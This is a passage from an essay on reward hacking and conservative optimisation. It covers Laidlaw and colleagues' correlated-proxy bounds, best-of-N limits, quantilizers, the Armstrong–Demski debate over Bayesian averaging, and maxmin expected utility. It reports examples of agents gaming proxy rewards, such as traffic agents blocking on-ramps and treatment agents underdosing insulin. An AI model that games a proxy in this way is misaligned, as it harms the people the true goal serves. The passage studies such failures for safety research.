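Recent work on reinforcement learning uses a similar idea but replaces the cut-off with a penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, meaning some reasonable way of behaving, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations that policy encounters. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. But an agent that maximises average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone behind them waits.

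Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an agent improves on the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy, and it rises steeply when the agent takes actions the base policy rarely takes. For a quantilizer, it is at most 1/q − 1. In the hundred-action example, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees that picking from the top ten beats imitation, but a correlation of 0.8 does not.

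Laidlaw and colleagues compute the divergence over the situations an agent reaches as well as its choices in each one, which addresses much of Taylor's worry about repeated decisions. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, an agent can save money by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step. Each choice looks nearly normal, but the patient's glucose eventually ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on the choices alone can't generally guarantee an improvement.

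The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
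| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevents the collapse in every task, though in the pandemic task the agent gains little over the base policy. These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Designers who don't know the true reward can't choose the strength that way, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

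Liu and colleagues train an agent against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Like Armstrong's μ, this is a worst-case rule, but it covers an infinite set of candidates. It reduces to maximising the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the base policy. In their experiments, the method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and comparable true rewards. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features absent from training, which is an example of Armstrong's missing-variable problem. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) applies a similar bound to robots that plan using rewards learned from human preferences, and derives a threshold for when they should not search at all.

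### Limiting best-of-N sampling

Coste and colleagues keep the highest-scoring of N answers, a method known as best-of-N sampling. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as before, so the expected hidden cost has the same upper bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The quantilizer gets more proxy utility under the same bound. The best of ten answers outscores another random answer about 91% of the time, whereas a random answer from the top 10% does so 95% of the time.

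As N grows, the bound on best-of-N gets weaker, and the true quality of the answers can fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point at which further optimisation stops helping the "hacking threshold", and proposes hedging towards the base distribution to stay below it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as N increased. Their alternative weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and accuracy did not fall in the same way.

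They assume a limit on the reward model's average squared error, whereas Taylor limits the average error. If the average squared error in the hundred-action example is at most 1, the proxy can't overrate any single action by more than 10, so always taking the action the proxy rates highest guarantees 90 instead of 0. Designers who worry about rare, enormous errors have little reason to accept that assumption.

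Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrive at Taylor's rule, apparently independently. They look for the policy with the highest expected score after a penalty for making answers more than M times as likely as the base model does. The solution is to sample from the top 1/M of the base model's answers, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. For M = 10, a program can approximate this by drawing a thousand answers and returning a random one of the best hundred. Drawing more answers makes the approximation more accurate, but the program still picks from the top tenth, so the guarantee does not weaken.

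Sriraman and Block prove that this rule is close to optimal, but they measure success by how often its answers beat those of the base model. A slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one each count as one loss. Taylor's bound accounts for the size of the losses, which matters more if a single bad action could do enormous harm.

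## Can every reason for caution become part of a Bayesian average?

Armstrong's main claim, which he admits he has not fully proved, is that designers can build any good reason for caution into the average. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he suggests that one such reason might be a theorem limiting how badly using the minimum can go wrong. Somebody might be able to prove one because the minimum depends only on the worst case. Designers who knew the theorem, he says, could use it to design a better average.

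Armstrong also allows that, in practice, a crude minimum could be safer than an elaborate average if people are "too clever" when they try to write down all their real preferences and fill the average with mistakes. Ideally the AI would correct for this, but the designers would have to program it to allow for people's biases in estimating their own biases, and they may not be able to. He still expects the average to be safer, because the minimum has definite failures and most of what people learn from the minimum would help them design the average too.

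Armstrong doesn't apply the argument to quantilizers, but they test it well because Taylor proved the sort of theorem he imagines. If he is right, designers should be able to turn the quantilizer's guarantee into a belief about hidden harms, and an agent that maximises expected utility under that belief should do at least as well as the quantilizer.

### The belief that makes quantilizing optimal

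Quantilizing is the agent's best strategy in a game against an adversary who chooses the hidden costs. In the example with a hundred actions, the proxy scores g run from 1 to 100, and the adversary has a total cost of 100 to distribute among the actions. The agent can guarantee itself 86.36 on average by picking at random from the 14 actions with the highest scores.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games of this kind, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The most that one player can guarantee by randomising is equal to the lowest result to which the other player can hold them. So the adversary must have a pattern of costs that keeps the agent to 86.36 whatever it does. The pattern is

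hidden cost = max(g − 86.36, 0).

The proxy overrates action 100 by 13.64, action 99 by 12.64 and so on down to action 87, by 0.64. These overestimates add up to 100. Each of the top 14 actions is then really worth 86.36, and no other action is worth more than 86. This is the least favourable belief, the one under which the best response does worst. An agent that holds it cannot do better than quantilize, so Armstrong's claim passes the first part of the test.

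But the same agent has no reason to prefer quantilizing to taking action 100 every time, or action 87, because all 14 actions have the same expected value. If the belief is wrong, always taking action 100 guarantees only 0, and always taking action 87 guarantees only −13. Only an even random choice among the 14 guarantees 86.36. The designers would have to add the randomising as a tie-break, and their reason would be that they don't trust the belief.

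Another Bayesian might think that a single action, the trap, carries the whole penalty of 100 and that each action is equally likely to be the trap. Action 100 then has an expected value of 99, against 92.5 for the quantilizer, so this agent takes action 100 and accepts a 1% risk of getting 0. Risk aversion would not change its choice. A random pick from the top 14 has the same 1% chance of being the trap, and a lower action gives a worse result than action 100 would, both when the chosen action is the trap and when it isn't. Randomising helps only if the agent might be wrong about where the trap is likely to be.

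Armstrong could fairly reply that this second belief is naive, because Goodhart's law is a reason to expect overrated actions near the top, and the designers should include that in the average. But the least favourable belief depends on which options the agent has. Suppose the designers forbid the agent to take the top five actions, while people keep taking them as often as before. The adversary would waste any cost placed on those five, so the pattern becomes max(g − 81.36, 0). The believed cost of action 90 rises from 3.64 to 8.64, although nobody has learned anything about it.

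Changing the proxy has a similar effect. Suppose the hidden cost is the risk of a market crash, and the designers give the agent a new task whose proxy ranks the same actions in the opposite order. The least favourable belief would now be that crashes come from the 14 actions that used to rank lowest. An ordinary prior is what somebody believes about crashes before knowing which task comes next, but the designers can only work out the least favourable belief afterwards, because they derive it from the decision.

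The game extends to an agent that makes a series of decisions, provided that the hidden penalty is a sum over the situations the agent passes through. The agent then limits how much more often it reaches any situation than the base policy does. A program can find the best policy in a reasonable time, so the caution does not make the problem fundamentally harder to compute. This agent generally needs to randomise, whereas an ordinary maximiser in the same environment never does.

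Jeremy Gillen's post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* applies the same reasoning to an agent that has a distribution over utility functions and a limit on how unreliable that distribution is. The agent chooses the action probabilities with the best worst-case value, which often, but not always, makes it a quantilizer. A commenter remarked that almost every way of holding back an optimiser is optimal for some worst-case problem, just as one can trivially describe almost any optimisation as Bayesian. If so, finding a belief that matches a conservative rule means little unless someone holds that belief for reasons other than wanting the rule.

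### An opponent who lays mines

A reader of Armstrong's 2021 post described a case with a real adversary. A vehicle has to get from A to B, and every route crosses places where an enemy may have buried landmines. The enemy has a limited number of mines, some of which may be duds, and wants the vehicle to hit a live one. In Armstrong's model, the mined places are the V2 variables that really count, except that an opponent has chosen them. If the driver can predict the enemy's choice, or even put probabilities on it, averaging works. Otherwise, the reader argued, the driver has to find the worst distribution of mines the enemy could choose and respond with a mixed strategy, which means picking a route at random with fixed probabilities. The reader thought this looked a lot like using the minimum μ.

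Suppose there are ten equally long routes and one mine. A driver who always takes the same route can expect the enemy to mine it, but one who picks a route uniformly at random has a 10% chance of hitting the mine, wherever it is. Armstrong's μ doesn't favor picking at random, because it scores each route separately, and every route's worst case is that it has the mine. The reader's rule takes the minimum only after averaging over the driver's random choice, as Taylor's does.

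The example partly supports Armstrong as well. A competent enemy would study the routes before laying the mines, so the least favourable belief is a sensible forecast here, even though it depends on which routes are available. That belief is harder to defend as a forecast when nobody is choosing the hidden costs.

### Demski's objections and Armstrong's replies

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, had already questioned the Bayesian approach in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). His intuition is that if a roughly correct proxy becomes dangerous when an agent optimises it hard, averaging several of them just produces another proxy with the same problem. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to think it won't fail.

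Averaging also gives an agent little reason to hedge. In the comments, Demski imagines an AI that thinks it equally likely that people want paperclips or staples. The AI could make objects that serve as both, but if these take more material than a plain paperclip or staple, it may do better on average by filling the universe with just one of the two.

A commenter replied that an uncertain AI would ask first, because if even one plausible utility function rated a plan very low, finding out whether that function was correct would be very valuable. Demski partly agreed, but said the AI would not use a galaxy's resources, or take people apart atom by atom, to settle the last details of their preferences. Eventually it would be left with candidate utility functions that its evidence couldn't distinguish, and would optimise their average.

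Demski mentioned the alternative of raising each candidate's score to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. A score of zero under any candidate then makes the product zero. If paperclips and staples were equally likely to be the right goal and each needed the same resources, the agent would make equal amounts of both. Demski expected this rule to have its own problems, but it shows that sacrificing one candidate for another results from the designers' choice to average.

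#### Calibration

The next objection concerns what Demski calls regressional Goodhart, one of the types described in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). An agent that picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick one that is too high, so it will be predictably disappointed. A Bayesian with the right prior corrects for this. *AISC team report* (2023), by a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, includes an example in which the proxy is much less accurate for some actions than for others. A moderately high score is good evidence that an action is valuable, but an extremely high score is mostly evidence that the proxy is inaccurate for that action. The expected true value rises with the score and then falls back towards the average, so the Bayesian passes over the top-scoring actions.

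That only works if the agent has the right beliefs about the errors. Otherwise, as the AI Safety Camp team points out, the agent maximises an estimate of the correct average, and that estimate is itself a proxy. The designers could add beliefs about how wrong the first beliefs might be, but those would be estimates too. This is a problem for Armstrong's advice to put every worry into the mixture, because the agent can overoptimise the improved mixture as well.

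Demski would prefer a guarantee of calibration, meaning that the agent eventually notices and corrects any systematic error in its estimates. Suppose options that it rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated agent would learn to mark them down, and might then choose options rated about 0.989. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee this in general. Demski thought that Armstrong's robot, which learns that people always guess low, came close to this idea. But an agent can calibrate itself only on the kinds of cases it often meets, so calibration gives little protection against extreme outcomes that it has rarely or never seen.

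#### Realizability

Bayesian methods often need realizability, the assumption that the truth is one of the agent's hypotheses. Without it, the agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it collects. Demski thinks the assumption is unrealistic, because the agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any model it can hold. He accepts that maximising expected value is the best policy if the probabilities exactly represent the designers' uncertainty, but a real program would only approximate that uncertainty. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, sees a similar problem for decision theory generally, because people who apply it usually have to maximise a simplified measure of what they value, which does harm under some conditions.

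In reply to Demski, Armstrong fully agreed that his own approach needs realizability, but said he could secure it by definition. In his research at the time, the correct utility function was whatever a specified process would construct from observations of people, so a large enough set of candidates would have to include it. He also thought an agent needn't foresee every problem, as long as it would recognise each one as a problem when it came up. Demski was not persuaded, partly because he thought people don't exactly have a utility function, though he said he might not have fully absorbed Armstrong's point. Defining the right answer as the output of a process makes it realizable, but the designers then have to get the process right.

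#### A true utility with little weight

The agent may sacrifice the true utility function even if it is among the candidates. Demski points out that a candidate's probability sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, but does not guarantee it a share of the resources. On a first analysis, he says, the agent is sure to give the true function some consideration only if its probability is above one half.

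Suppose every candidate function ranges from 0 to 1 and the true one has a probability of 40%. An outcome that scores 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others averages 0.6. An outcome that scores 1 under the true function and 0.3 under the others averages 0.58, so the agent chooses the outcome that is worthless under the true function. If the true function had a probability of 60%, the agent could always average at least 0.6 by choosing the outcome that is best under it. The other functions can contribute at most 0.4, so the true function must contribute at least 0.2, and the chosen outcome must score at least a third under it.

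Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold applies only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key variable causes a steep loss, the agent has more reason to protect it. Suppose a compromise gives every candidate half of its maximum. It then beats sacrificing the true function only if that function has a probability above 50%. Now suppose most of the loss under each candidate comes from losing its key variable altogether, and a compromise that preserves all the key variables gives every candidate 90% of its maximum. This compromise wins whenever the true function has a probability above 10%.

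So Armstrong's reply greatly weakens the objection, but 10% is still a lot for one function among thousands of candidates. Demski hoped that overlap between the candidates would also help. Plausible candidates all have to fit the same evidence about people, so they should have much in common, and it may be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. He doubted this would be enough, because the candidates agree mainly about familiar situations, and an agent looking for very high scores will tend to find them in unfamiliar ones.

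#### Randomising

Demski's last objection is that dealing with an adversary seems to require mixed strategies, which the simple Bayesian argument leaves out. He regards quantilizing as a partial solution and likes that the agent can safely optimise harder as it becomes more certain of the utility function. He doesn't think that representing uncertainty, however carefully, makes unlimited optimisation safe. When a commenter said that a superintelligent adversary was something to avoid creating, Demski answered that an AI's own search for solutions might produce one by accident. He added that there needn't be an actual adversary, because imagining one is a convenient way to ask for a guarantee that holds across all the possibilities.

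None of Armstrong's three replies to the post discusses randomising. He concluded that he and Demski agreed that extra information about values could reduce Goodhart problems, and that it was unclear whether such information could eliminate them.

Armstrong had doubts of his own that year. Discussing his April post with Wei Dai, he said that an AI sorting acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones would be constructing new concepts, and that making those boundaries work was "not well described in any Bayesian framework". In December, he wrote that it would be "foolish to just be Bayesian" if the learning process gave the ideal function too low a probability. He said the designers should try to raise the probability or, as a second best, force the AI to be more "fair" between the candidates. Armstrong recommends this second option, a conservative rule, when the designers know that their probabilities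 are wrong but can't fix them.

### When no single prior is warranted

Some decision theorists reject Armstrong's demand that a reason for caution should become a probability. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that an agent can satisfy reasonable axioms while holding a set of priors instead of just one. The agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest, a rule called maxmin expected utility. The quantilizer follows this rule, with a set containing every belief under which the average hidden cost is at most k.

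The bold plan scores 10 under the first candidate function and −20 under the second, while the timid plan scores 4 under both. Suppose the designers can say only that the second candidate has a probability between 5% and 30%. The bold plan's expected score could be as low as 1, at 30%, so the agent chooses the timid plan. If the bold plan scored 1,000 under the first candidate, its lowest expected score would be 694 and the agent would choose it. Maxmin expected utility therefore lets the agent weigh large gains against a danger, which Armstrong's μ does not.

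A third plan scores 0 under the first candidate and 30 under the second. Its expected score could be as low as 1.5, if the second candidate has a probability of 5%, so the agent prefers the timid plan to this one too. No Bayesian could have both preferences, because preferring the timid plan to the bold one requires a probability above 20% for the second candidate, and preferring it to the third plan requires one below about 13%. But if the agent tosses a coin between the bold plan and the third plan, its expected score is 5 under either candidate, which is better than the timid plan. A Bayesian never gains by tossing a coin, because the average of two plans' expected scores can't exceed the higher one. The coin toss protects the agent when it doesn't know the probability, as the random choice among 14 actions protects the quantilizer.

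Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have extended this approach to agents that learn, in a theory called infra-Bayesianism, which they began publishing in 2020. In this theory, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole world. An agent watching a stream of ones and zeros could have the hypothesis that every second digit is 0 and leave the rest unspecified, whereas an ordinary Bayesian needs probabilities for all the digits. The agent can learn this pattern and plan for the worst about the other digits, even if they come from a process too complicated for it to model. This partly addresses Demski's concern about realizability, because the truth only has to fit one of the partial descriptions.

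Armstrong could still ask where the set of priors comes from. In the original example, the agent would choose the bold plan if the upper limit on the second candidate's probability were 19%, and the timid plan if it were 21%. The designers would have to defend their choice of limit much as they would have to defend a prior.
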